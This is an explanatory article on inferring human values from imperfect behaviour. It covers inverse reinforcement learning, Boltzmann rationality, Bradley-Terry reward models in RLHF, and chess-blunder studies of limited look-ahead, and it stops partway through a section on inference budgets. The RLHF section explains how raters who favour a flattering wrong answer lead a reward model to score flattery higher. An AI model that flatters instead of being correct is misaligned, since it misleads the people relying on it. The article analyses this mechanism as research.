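# Inferring human values from imperfect human behaviour

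## Why behaviour is evidence of values but not a copy of them

Inferring human values from behaviour means working out what people want by watching what they do. It is a research problem in artificial intelligence, related to older problems in economics, psychology and philosophy. The main difficulty is that people regularly act against their own wants. They forget things, misread situations, stop reasoning too soon, and give in to impulses they quickly regret. A method that takes every action at face value will treat those mistakes as preferences. AI researchers care about the problem because a machine built to help people needs information about what would help them, and nobody has managed to write down a complete list of what people want.

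A chess player who is trying to win can still lose by making a move that lets the opponent force a win. An observer who can calculate every line of play to the end will see that the move allows this. Suppose the observer also assumes that players are perfectly rational, meaning that they always choose the action that best serves their aims. A perfectly rational player who wanted to win would have avoided the move, so the observer validly concludes that this player wanted to lose.

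The example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) mentions in passing that when two humans play chess, one usually loses, "but not on purpose!" *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) applies the point to Go, using the match that former world champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Sedol played at least one move that guaranteed defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. Russell infers that Sedol preferred to win but had computational limits that kept him from finding the right move. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the fullest version, in which a machine that watches a human make a losing chess move and assumes perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose".

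The Go example shows more clearly than the chess one that the false inference requires an observer who plays better than the person. An observer too weak to see that a move loses will draw no wrong conclusion from it. If machines assume that people are perfectly rational, the problem therefore gets worse as the machines become more capable.

### Why a machine would learn values from people at all

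Most AI systems, in Russell's description, follow a "standard model": people define a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. That works for chess, where the objective is easy to state. It works badly for most of life, because people leave things out when they write objectives down, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote. His alternative rests on three principles, which in the 2019 wording come to this:

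1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell changed "values" in the 2017 essay to "preferences" in the book because "values" suggests moral opinions, and he meant anything a person might care about, from pizza to the survival of the species. Here, "values" has that broad sense. He also made the third principle stronger. In 2017 he wrote that machines *can* learn about values by observing people's choices, and in 2019 that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences.

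Uncertainty has practical work to do in this scheme. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to let anyone switch it off. If it is unsure, it can treat a person's reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and so it has a reason to allow it. But the benefit depends on reading people correctly, and that goes for all the evidence Russell wants to use, which includes requests, commands, inaction and even the way people arrange their houses. (Vases stand in the middle of the table because people would rather they didn't fall off.)

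Russell ties preferences closely to behaviour because it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference exists if it had no effect on any choice a person makes or might hypothetically make. The chess player's wish to win does not show in the losing move, but it would show if someone pointed out the opponent's reply and offered to let the player take the move back. A person's actual and hypothetical choices together carry information about their preferences, but the particular behaviour a machine observes may carry very little of it or be misleading.

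### Rewards, policies and planners

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state, and an umbrella is enough to introduce it. Nora leaves for work each morning and either takes an umbrella or leaves it in the hall. Carrying it all day is a small nuisance, which we can score as −1. Getting soaked is much worse, say −10. Staying dry with empty hands scores 0. A rule of this kind, which gives each situation and action a number for how good it is for the person, is a *reward function*. (Russell's formal version attaches the number to the step from one state of the world to the next by way of an action, which comes to the same thing for present purposes.)

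A *policy* describes what Nora does in every situation, including on which kinds of mornings she takes the umbrella. The reward function describes the purpose of that behaviour.

A *planner* is the process that turns a person's values into a policy. If Nora's planner were perfectly rational, she would compare −1 for taking the umbrella with −10 × *p* for leaving it, where *p* is the chance of rain, and she would take it whenever *p* was above one in ten. Her real planner is the thinking she does at ten to eight, including its shortcuts and lapses. Russell calls much the same thing "cognitive architecture".

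So values and beliefs go into a planner, and behaviour comes out. In symbols, with *R* for the reward function, *b* for the person's beliefs, *P* for the planner and π for the policy:

π = *P*(*R*, *b*)

An observer sees some of π and wants to infer *R*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning a machine starts with rewards and learns how to behave. Russell traces the idea to 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one but did not know what reward signal to use. While walking downhill to the supermarket, he noticed how the slope and uneven paving changed his gait, and realised that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed the rewards.

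Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defining the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Calling the behaviour optimal assumes that the planner *P* is perfect, so only the reward function *R* remains to be found.

Even if a person acts optimally, many different reward functions could explain her behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since every action is then equally good. They proposed a rule of thumb that prefers reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

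One morning the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain and Nora leaves without her umbrella. Let *w* be how bad it is for her to get soaked, in units of the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. An observer who assumes that she plans perfectly and has a correct belief about the weather will infer that 0.8 × *w* is at most 1, so *w* is at most 1.25 and getting soaked is barely worse for her than carrying the umbrella. The true value is 10. If the observer instead assumes that Nora read the wrong forecast and thought the chance of rain was 5%, the observer can conclude only that *w* is at most 20, which is correct but not very informative. The same action leads to different conclusions because the observer uses a different *human model*, the planner and beliefs that the observer assumes the person has.

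This is why Russell says that the machine must take people's actual cognitive mechanisms into account. He calls learning enough about those mechanisms a very serious research problem for AI, psychology and neuroscience together. He suggests that humans have a head start because they can use their own minds to simulate other people's. A child can reason that if she wanted something she would do just what her mother is doing, so her mother must want it. Russell wrote in 2019 that machines lack this advantage. Language models trained on human writing have since narrowed the gap, at least in predicting behaviour. But predicting that Nora will leave the umbrella doesn't require knowing whether she meant to, and the researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even unlimited data on behaviour would not by itself be enough to work out what people intend.

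### What imitation copies

A machine could avoid inferring values by learning a person's policy and reproducing it. Such imitation is simple and appealing for safety, since a faithful imitator does nothing that a person would not have done.

An imitator also copies every mistake. A perfect copy of Nora's policy leaves the umbrella in the hall on the wet morning. The usual measure of such a loss is *regret*, which is how much worse an outcome is, by a given reward function, than the best available one. Leaving the umbrella that morning has an expected score of −8 and taking it scores −1, so Nora's regret is 7. The imitator's regret is also 7, and more training data doesn't reduce it, because it only makes the copy more exact. Similarly, a chess program that copied the loser of our game would play the losing move. To do better, a machine needs some way to separate the player's goal from how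 the player pursued it.

A reward function, if one can get it, doesn't have this limit. A machine that knows Nora hates getting wet can hand her the umbrella. It can also cope when circumstances change. Ng and Russell had this advantage in mind when they called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If Nora moves to a city where it never rains, her old habits are of little use to the machine, but she still dislikes getting soaked.

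A machine can learn what a person wants without coming to want it too. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner likes coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself. The same distinction answers a common worry about learning from bad people. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that copied him would take bribes too, but one that correctly inferred his values would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and would look for ways to help that harm nobody. Russell acknowledges that this doesn't resolve every case, and that machines may need a different approach to people who actively want others to suffer.

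How much the gap between behaviour and values matters depends on how good the person is at the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng set out to teach machines skills such as driving by having them learn from an expert. They modelled the expert as trying to maximise a reward function that is hard to write down. Treating behaviour as close to optimal is a reasonable approximation for a skilled driver on an ordinary road, but a poor one for someone choosing a pension, which is the kind of decision where people could most use help.

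### The economists' version

Economists faced this problem decades earlier, and many avoided it by defining preference in terms of choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became *revealed preference* theory. Under this theory, if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that she prefers the first, and the economist doesn't need to know anything about her state of mind. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, classical utility theory began with preference and derived choice from it, whereas revealed preference theory begins with choice and treats preference as a formal way of representing it. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes two economists who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms.

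On the strictest reading, the chess player cannot have made a mistake, because choosing the move means ranking it above the others. On this reading, the player has no separate desire to win that the move could fail to serve.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to equating choice with preference, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, part of his argument is that saying behaviour "reveals" a preference presupposes an inner state for it to reveal, so whether behaviour does reveal that state is an open, empirical question. For example, people sometimes act to hide what they want.

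Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further, arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. This challenged economists' hope of judging whether choices were rational from their consistency alone. Sen's example is a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when two are left. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. Her choices are consistent once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple. The guest makes no error, so behaviour can mislead an observer about what someone would like even when the planner works perfectly, because the observer has left out something she cares about.

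In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that economists need to refer to mental states to some extent when they describe a person's options, but denies that this undermines the theory. That reply handles part of the chess case. The player saw the move as "a promising attack", not as "a move that loses by force", and under that description the choice fits a wish to win. Hausman (2023) answers Thoma and other critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* and still holds that the theory is untenable. In his view, preferences in economics are and ought to be a person's own overall comparative judgements of the alternatives.

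Who is right may matter little to someone forecasting demand for umbrellas, but it matters to a machine meant to act for Nora, because the machine will sometimes have to choose between what she does and what she wants. Thoma's concession already takes her beliefs into account, but it doesn't obviously help when she has the right description of her options and still picks badly. Russell sides with Sen on the main question, treating choices between options that people only half understand as indirect evidence of their preferences rather than as the preferences themselves.

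### Four ways for behaviour to depart from values

Nora's forgotten umbrella could have come about in several ways, and they call for different human models.

She may have meant to take the umbrella but walked out without it because the phone rang. If such lapses are random, she will take it much more often than not over many wet mornings, and an observer who watches for long enough can average the lapses out.

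Or Nora thought only about the walk to the bus, which was dry, and not about the walk home. Limited look-ahead is unavoidable. Russell estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion motor-control choices in a lifetime, which is too many for anyone to plan. People work inside nested routines instead, and generally consider only the options that belong to the current routine. Even excellent chess players can calculate only so far ahead, and researchers have measured how often they blunder. Averaging over many choices does not remove this kind of error, because Nora will make it every time the morning is dry and the evening is wet.

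Perhaps she had read yesterday's forecast, and her choice was the right one for the weather she expected. People can also have false beliefs about their own tastes. Some people find durian sublime, and others compare it to sewage. Russell, who had deliberately never tried the fruit, points out that someone might avoid it at all costs because she is wrongly convinced she would hate it. Her refusals would be quite bad evidence of what she would enjoy, though they would show what she believes.

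The remaining possibility is temptation. Nora knew the forecast, had thought about the walk home, and had resolved the night before to take the umbrella. But in the morning it was upstairs and she already had her coat on, so she left without it. In Russell's example, a woman says she wishes she didn't want cake so much. He reads her as already preferring a future in which she eats less cake, and as wanting to change her cognitive architecture so that her behaviour follows that preference more closely. This is a natural reading, but an observer who saw only how much cake she eats could as easily conclude that she likes cake and says otherwise for the sake of appearances.

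Actions driven by strong emotion are especially hard to read as evidence of values. Russell imagines a frustrated mother who slaps her ten-year-old and may regret it immediately. He writes that a robot watching should typically, though not always, attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than a considered wish to hurt the child. The slap looks the same in either case, so the robot cannot tell them apart from the slap alone.

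## Treating mistakes as random noise

A robot that sees a mother slap her child once can still compare how probable the slap would be if she wanted to hurt the child with how probable it would be if she didn't. To do this, it needs a model of human behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability, including mistakes. A model that assumes perfect rationality doesn't work, because it gives every mistake a probability of zero.

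The most common replacement is *Boltzmann rationality*. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that their errors are random and rarer the more they cost. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to the exponential of β (beta) times its value:

Pr(*a*) = exp(β × *Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × *Q*(*b*))

The sum runs over every action *b* the person could take. *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* under the person's own reward function, counting the immediate reward and the later rewards the action leads to on average. β is the *rationality coefficient*, which controls how strongly value affects choice.

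On a morning with an 80% chance of rain, taking the umbrella scores −1 for Nora and leaving it scores −8. If her β is 0.5, the odds that she takes it are exp(0.5 × 7), or about 33 to 1, so she leaves it on about 3% of such mornings. When the chance of rain is 20%, leaving it scores only −2, so the odds drop to 1.6 to 1 and she leaves it 38% of the time. At β = 0, she picks each option half the time, whatever the scores. As β becomes very large, she almost never picks the worse option, and the model approaches perfect rationality.

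β means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. If we doubled all of Nora's scores and halved her β, every probability would stay the same. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, draws the consequence that choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. A careless person who cares a great deal looks exactly like a careful person who cares a little.

### Where the formula comes from

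The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a *choice axiom* in 1959. Decision Science News explains that the axiom implies a ratio rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, provided every strength is positive. Adding a third option to a menu therefore never changes the relative odds of the other two. Setting each option's strength to the exponential of its reward turns Luce's rule into Boltzmann rationality.

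The exponential form follows from assuming that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. Given three options, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Adding differences in value therefore has to multiply odds, and the exponential is the only increasing function that behaves this way. The argument needs at least three options, and Pitis points out that with only two, other curves also satisfy the assumption.

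Robotics researchers reached the same formula by a different argument. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn from noisy, imperfect records of real driving. Many probability distributions over routes fit such a record. They chose the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most spread out and so assumes the least beyond the data. In that distribution, better routes are exponentially more probable.

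Economists had their own version, in which a person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random private shock that the economist can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching settings, this model and the maximum-entropy model predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of choices could be used to tell them apart. But they explain the morning when Nora leaves her umbrella differently. In the economists' model, she made no mistake, because she had a reason that day which nobody else could see. The formula describes only the variation in her choices, and calling that variation error takes a further step.

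### From moves to a probability over wants

*Bayes' rule* turns the human model around. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. It then multiplies each prior by the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as observed, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

Pr(*R* | *a*) ∝ Pr(*a* | *R*) × Pr(*R*)

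Suppose a chess position has one winning move and one losing move. To a player who wants to win, the winning move is worth 1 and the losing move 0. To a player who wants to lose, the values are reversed. Suppose also that β is 2 and the observer starts out 99% sure that the player wants to win.

The player makes the losing move. Someone who wants to win does this with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. Someone who wants to lose does it with probability exp(2) / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.88. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.99 × 0.12 ≈ 0.118 for "wants to win" and 0.01 × 0.88 ≈ 0.0088 for "wants to lose". Dividing the second number by the total gives the observer's new probability that the player wants to lose, about 7%.

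The observer began with odds of 1 to 99 that the player wants to lose, and each losing move multiplies those odds by 0.88 / 0.12, which is exp(2), or about 7.4. A second losing move raises the probability to 36%. After a third, the odds are about 403 to 99, a probability of 80%.

The answer depends heavily on β. Here is the probability of "wants to lose" for three values, always starting from 1%:

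| β | After one losing move | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 4 | 36% | 97% | over 99.9% |

An observer with β = 4 expects a player who wants to win to blunder less than 2% of the time in such a position, so it treats each blunder as strong evidence that the player does not want to win.

The model works very well for the errors it describes, as in the case of Nora and the ringing phone. Each winning move divides the odds that the player wants to lose by 7.4, and each losing move multiplies them by the same factor. A player who wants to win and slips at random 12% of the time will make about seven winning moves for each losing one, so the evidence quickly favours the right conclusion. After nine winning moves and one blunder, the observer with β = 2 puts the chance that the player wants to lose at about one in a billion.

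### Slips and habits

The Boltzmann observer reached 80% by multiplying the probabilities of the three blunders, which is valid only if the blunders were independent given what the player wanted. Suppose instead that the player fell into the same trap three times because of a blind spot. To keep the numbers the same, say that 12% of players who want to win have this blind spot and always fall into the trap, while the rest never do, and that 88% of players who want to lose know how to use the trap and always use it. The first blunder still raises the probability that the player wants to lose from 1% to 7%. The second and third add no evidence, because anyone who made the first was certain to make the others, so the correct probability after all three is still 7%.

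Changing β doesn't solve this. For any β above zero, the formula gives the better of two moves a probability of more than one half. If the player walks into the trap nine times out of ten, no value of β makes that likely for someone who wants to win. The observer can set β to zero and learn nothing from the moves, or it can conclude that the player wants what the trap leads to. If it also knows that the player wins most other positions, and its reward functions are flexible enough, it may decide that the player wants to win but also likes this move.

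Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. An observer would expect route A again on day five. A Boltzmann model that knows the goal is to reach the office still predicts route B with high confidence, because it assumes that past actions carry no information about future ones once the goal is known.

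Laidlaw and Dragan also tested Boltzmann rationality on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game was known, so the model only had to predict the next action. On all three kitchen layouts it was no more accurate than random guessing. They conclude that if the model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour. This is too strong, because an observer can predict a player's moves badly and still rank "wants to win" above "wants to lose", which is all the inference needs. But the result does weaken the usual defence of the model, which is that it describes people roughly correctly.

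*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality can't account for all the ways people fall short of acting optimally. The chess case suggests that noise is a bad model of any error a person would repeat, whether it comes from short look-ahead, an uncorrected false belief or a recurring temptation.

### The same formula in the training of language models

Developers of language models use this human model too. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to train a *reward model*, a network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. To get from picks to scores they need an assumption about how people pick, and the standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It is the Boltzmann formula for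 two options:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r* is the score. With β = 1, an answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons.

This practice is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, builds the standard reward model on Bradley-Terry. Lambert also notes that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. For tasks with checkable answers, developers use verifiable rewards instead. Human comparisons remain the main tool for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

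Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically treat β as a fixed constant. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the same assumption in another form when it derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model by assuming that the noise is logistic with a scale of one.

Setting β to 1 assumes little about human rationality here, because the scores have no fixed scale and the reward model can compensate for any constant β by rescaling them. The assumptions that matter are that one β fits every rater and every question, and that raters' errors don't favour any particular kind of answer.

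Suppose raters compare a correct but dull answer with a wrong but flattering one, and 60% pick the flattering one. Because the formula treats mistakes as random noise, it gives the majority's choice the higher score, in this case by about 0.4 points. Collecting ten thousand more comparisons would make that estimate more precise but no less wrong.

The formula also has to treat disagreement between people as noise. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the reward model will represent them as one person who mildly prefers short answers and often picks long ones by mistake. Economists call the formula a binary logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters differ, it becomes an assumption about social choice, meaning whose preferences count and how much.

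### Repairs that keep the noise

**Measuring β.** In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β instead of assuming it. They gave people a known goal, recorded how well they pursued it, and chose the β that best fitted the results. A chess teacher could do the same by asking pupils to win and counting their blunders. In simulated navigation tasks where the errors were Boltzmann noise, a handful of calibration questions let the observer infer rewards about as well as it could with the true β.

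The team then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret for those who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moments of an experience, but not for those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In many cases a large gap remained between the fitted model and an observer who knew the exact bias. The team also ran a study with seven real users, who had to steer through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped when the users demonstrated a route. It made little difference when they only compared two routes, because their choices were nearly always right.

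So a fitted β is useful even for people who aren't Boltzmann-rational. But the calibration works only when somebody already knows the goal. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge assuming that one can "incept" a goal into a person's head. A β measured on an assigned task may also not apply to what the person does for her own reasons. In their simulations of over-optimistic people, the best-fitting β changed from one goal to the next.

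If the designer has to guess β, it is better to guess low. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. When a person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. The table of blunders shows the same asymmetry. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it, and reports that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to set β by hand. With a low guess, however, the observer expects many errors and so needs more data to learn anything.

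A person can be reliable in one situation and erratic in another. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, so a chess player could have a high β in simple endgames and a low one in tactically complicated positions.

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison in RLHF. A language model acts as judge and estimates how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The more likely the bias, the lower the β, and the less the comparison affects the reward model. They tested this on questions with one unbiased and one biased answer, simulating raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The model being trained initially gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time. Ordinary training with β = 1 reduced this to about 2%, and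 other constant values did no better. Setting β for each comparison raised it to 68%.

The improvement came from the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. So the method needs outside knowledge of which choices are mistakes, which the observer lacked in the first place. Horter and colleagues discuss the risk of paternalism when a machine overrules what people say they prefer, and respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

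Lowering β as far as 0 makes the observer ignore a choice, but never makes it count the choice as evidence for the opposite. The method worked because a quarter of the simulated choices were sound. If every rater had made the same error, the observer would have had nothing to learn from.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) counts similar options together to fix a different fault, which the formula inherits from Luce's axiom. If there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of one half. If two more paths are added on the right that are nearly the same as the first, the formula gives each of the four a quarter. The left path's probability has halved only because near-copies of the right path were added. The same problem arises with language models. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally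 good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, where the formula puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases.

The LESS model divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options surround it, so that a cluster of near-copies counts roughly as one. Bobu and colleagues tested it on online participants. When shown one path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw one path on the left and three on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicted that 23% of them would go left, LESS predicted 47.5%, and 41% did. LESS was closer, though the group had only 37 people.

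The fault affects inference as well as prediction. A Boltzmann observer learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many near-copies and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. LESS generally drew more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model from single demonstrations, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so these results don't show which model was more accurate.

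LESS needs someone to specify which features make two options similar. It also does not correct for repeated errors. Our chess position has only two moves, and the similarity between them is the same in both directions, so the correction cancels out and LESS gives the same 80% after three blunders.

Laidlaw and Dragan's fix applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions. A person draws one policy, with better policies exponentially more likely, and then sticks to it, so taking route A on Monday becomes evidence for route A on Tuesday. The same reasoning kept the chess observer at 7%, since a player with a blind spot has drawn a policy that includes it. On the Overcooked recordings, this model predicted people's actions nearly as well as an imitation model trained on far more human data, and it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes.

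Laidlaw and Dragan's model has not yet been used to infer what people want. They supplied the reward function and left inferring one to future work. The model also treats each person's habits as a separate random draw, whereas people tend to make the same errors. If three different players fall into the same trap, the model treats this as three independent accidents, and an observer trying to infer what such players want is back at 80%. Avoiding this requires some explanation of why people fall into the trap, for instance that they calculate only a few moves ahead.

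## Limited look-ahead: why strong players make losing moves

To test an explanation of why people fall into traps, researchers need many decisions in which they know for certain which choices were mistakes. Chess can supply these because computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces on the board by working backwards from finished games. The results are stored in *tablebases*, which list how each position ends if both sides play perfectly. Ordinary chess programs beat every human, but they can only estimate the outcome of most positions.

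Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to grade human chess moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They drew on about 200 million games played by amateurs on an internet chess server and about one million played by the world's strongest players in international tournaments. They kept only positions with at most six pieces, and dropped those in which the player to move was already lost, because no move there can be a blunder. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

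Nearly everyone in these games was presumably trying to win. The goal is therefore known, and the errors tell us about the planner.

### What solved endgames show about errors

Anderson and colleagues compared three possible influences on blunders: the player's skill, the time left on the clock, and the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty by *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 12 of a player's 20 legal moves would give up a win or a draw, the blunder potential is 0.6, and someone moving at random would blunder 60% of the time.

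People blunder much less often than they would if they chose moves at random. The overall pattern fits a rule in which each sound move is *c* times as likely as each blunder, with *c* about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the rule predicts blunder rates of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%. The rule is close to a Boltzmann model in which moves have only two possible values, so random noise describes the average over many positions quite well.

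The difficulty of a position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the blunder rate by more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it, even though a player with a 600-point advantage wins almost every game. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also studied games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves, and found that the blunder rate rose sharply only in about the last ten seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because they spent longer when they didn't know what to do.

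In a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, a program given only the blunder potential classified 73% of the moves correctly. A program given only the two players' ratings classified 55% correctly. Anderson and colleagues compare this to the *fundamental attribution error*, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character when the situation explains it better. An observer who sees a losing move and concludes that the player wanted to lose makes an extreme version of that error.

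Some endgame positions occur thousands of times in the amateur data, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different strengths in exactly the same position. In most of these positions stronger players blundered less, but in several they blundered more. In the paper's examples, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win could not have been a clever gamble. A Boltzmann model in which stronger players have a higher β can't produce this pattern, because raising β lowers the chance of a blunder in every position. Perhaps stronger players share a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions, though the data don't show whether they do.

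Anderson and colleagues also found that a player's chance of blundering was related to the replies available to the opponent. They compared positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders. A noise model that knows only which moves keep the result must predict the same blunder rate for all such positions. By counting the opponent's good and bad replies one move later, the researchers could still predict with about 70% accuracy whether a player would blunder, in balanced samples where guessing would give 50%. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when the opponent had many ways to go wrong afterwards, which made the blunder harder to punish. The relationship ran the other way in positions with only one possible blunder, and the researchers leave that as an open question.

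### How a short horizon produces a losing move

*Depth-limited search* is a simple model of how a player might miss a punishment. The player considers each of her moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, up to a fixed number of moves. She scores the final positions with a rule of thumb, such as counting the pieces. She then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for it, and plays the move with the best resulting score. The point at which she stops looking ahead is her *horizon*.

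Suppose one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent give checkmate five moves later, counting both sides' moves. A player who searches four moves deep scores taking the pawn at +1 and a quiet alternative at 0, so she takes the pawn. A player who searches six moves deep sees the checkmate and leaves the pawn alone. Both players want the same thing and reason the same way, and they differ only in how far ahead they search.

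Searching deeper to avoid such mistakes quickly takes too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and 729 million sequences of six. In *Humans* (2019), a talk about human cognition, the psychologist Tom Griffiths says the former world champion Garry Kasparov considered about three moves a second. Checking every sequence of four moves at that speed would take about three days. Human players have to ignore most sequences, so they sometimes miss the one that would beat them.

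The observer who assumed random noise with β = 2 started out 1% sure that the player wanted to lose and was 80% sure after three losing moves. Now suppose that the punishment lies beyond the player's horizon and that the two moves look equally good to her. She then picks the losing move half the time whether she wants to win or lose, because she can't see that it loses. An observer who takes her limited look-ahead into account therefore learns nothing from the move, and after three losing moves, or thirty, should still be 1% sure that she wants to lose.

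If the losing move wins a pawn, then under a model with limited look-ahead it is evidence that she wants to win. A short-sighted player who wants to win is drawn to the pawn, and one who wants to lose avoids it. With β = 2 and a pawn worth 1, the first takes it 88% of the time and the second 12%, so each time she takes it, the odds that she wants to lose fall by a factor of 7.4. Lowering β without limiting her look-ahead could never make the move evidence that she wants to win.

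Usually the observer won't know how far the player can see. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that she sees the punishment, in which case she behaves as the noise model predicts, and an even chance that both moves look equal to her. Here is the probability that she wants to lose under each of these models, always starting from 1%:

| What the observer assumes about the player | After one losing move | After three |
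|---|---|---|
| She sees the punishment and slips at random (β = 2) | 7% | 80% |
| She can't see it, and both moves look equal | 1% | 1% |
| She can't see it, and the losing move seems to win a pawn | 0.14% | 0.0025% |
| Even chance of the first or the second | 2% | 6% |

In the last row, the observer has learned mainly about her horizon from the three losing moves. The probability that she can't see the punishment has risen from 50% to 94%. If she then finds a winning move in a position so simple that any player would see the consequences, the remaining 6% drops below 1%. So an observer that takes horizons into account should learn most about a person's goals from decisions whose consequences the person could foresee.

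### Estimating the thinking along with the goal

By 18 months, children can work out what an adult was trying to do from a failed attempt. To give machines the same ability, researchers have built models of human behaviour that include how much thinking a person does. The machine cannot observe this amount, so it estimates it together with the person's goal.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the probability of an action in the Boltzmann formula depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to work out. In their maze example, an agent heads for an orange star when both it and a blue star are within easy reach. When the route to the orange star is just as long as before but harder to find, the agent goes for the blue one. A limit on search explains this change. Boltzmann noise doesn't, because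 the true values are the same in both cases, and no reward function makes both choices optimal.

Their model gives each decision a *budget* *k*, which says how long the person's planning runs before she acts. The observer doesn't see the budget, so it adds up the possibilities:

Pr(*a*) = Σ Pr(*k*) × Pr(*a* | *R*, *k*)

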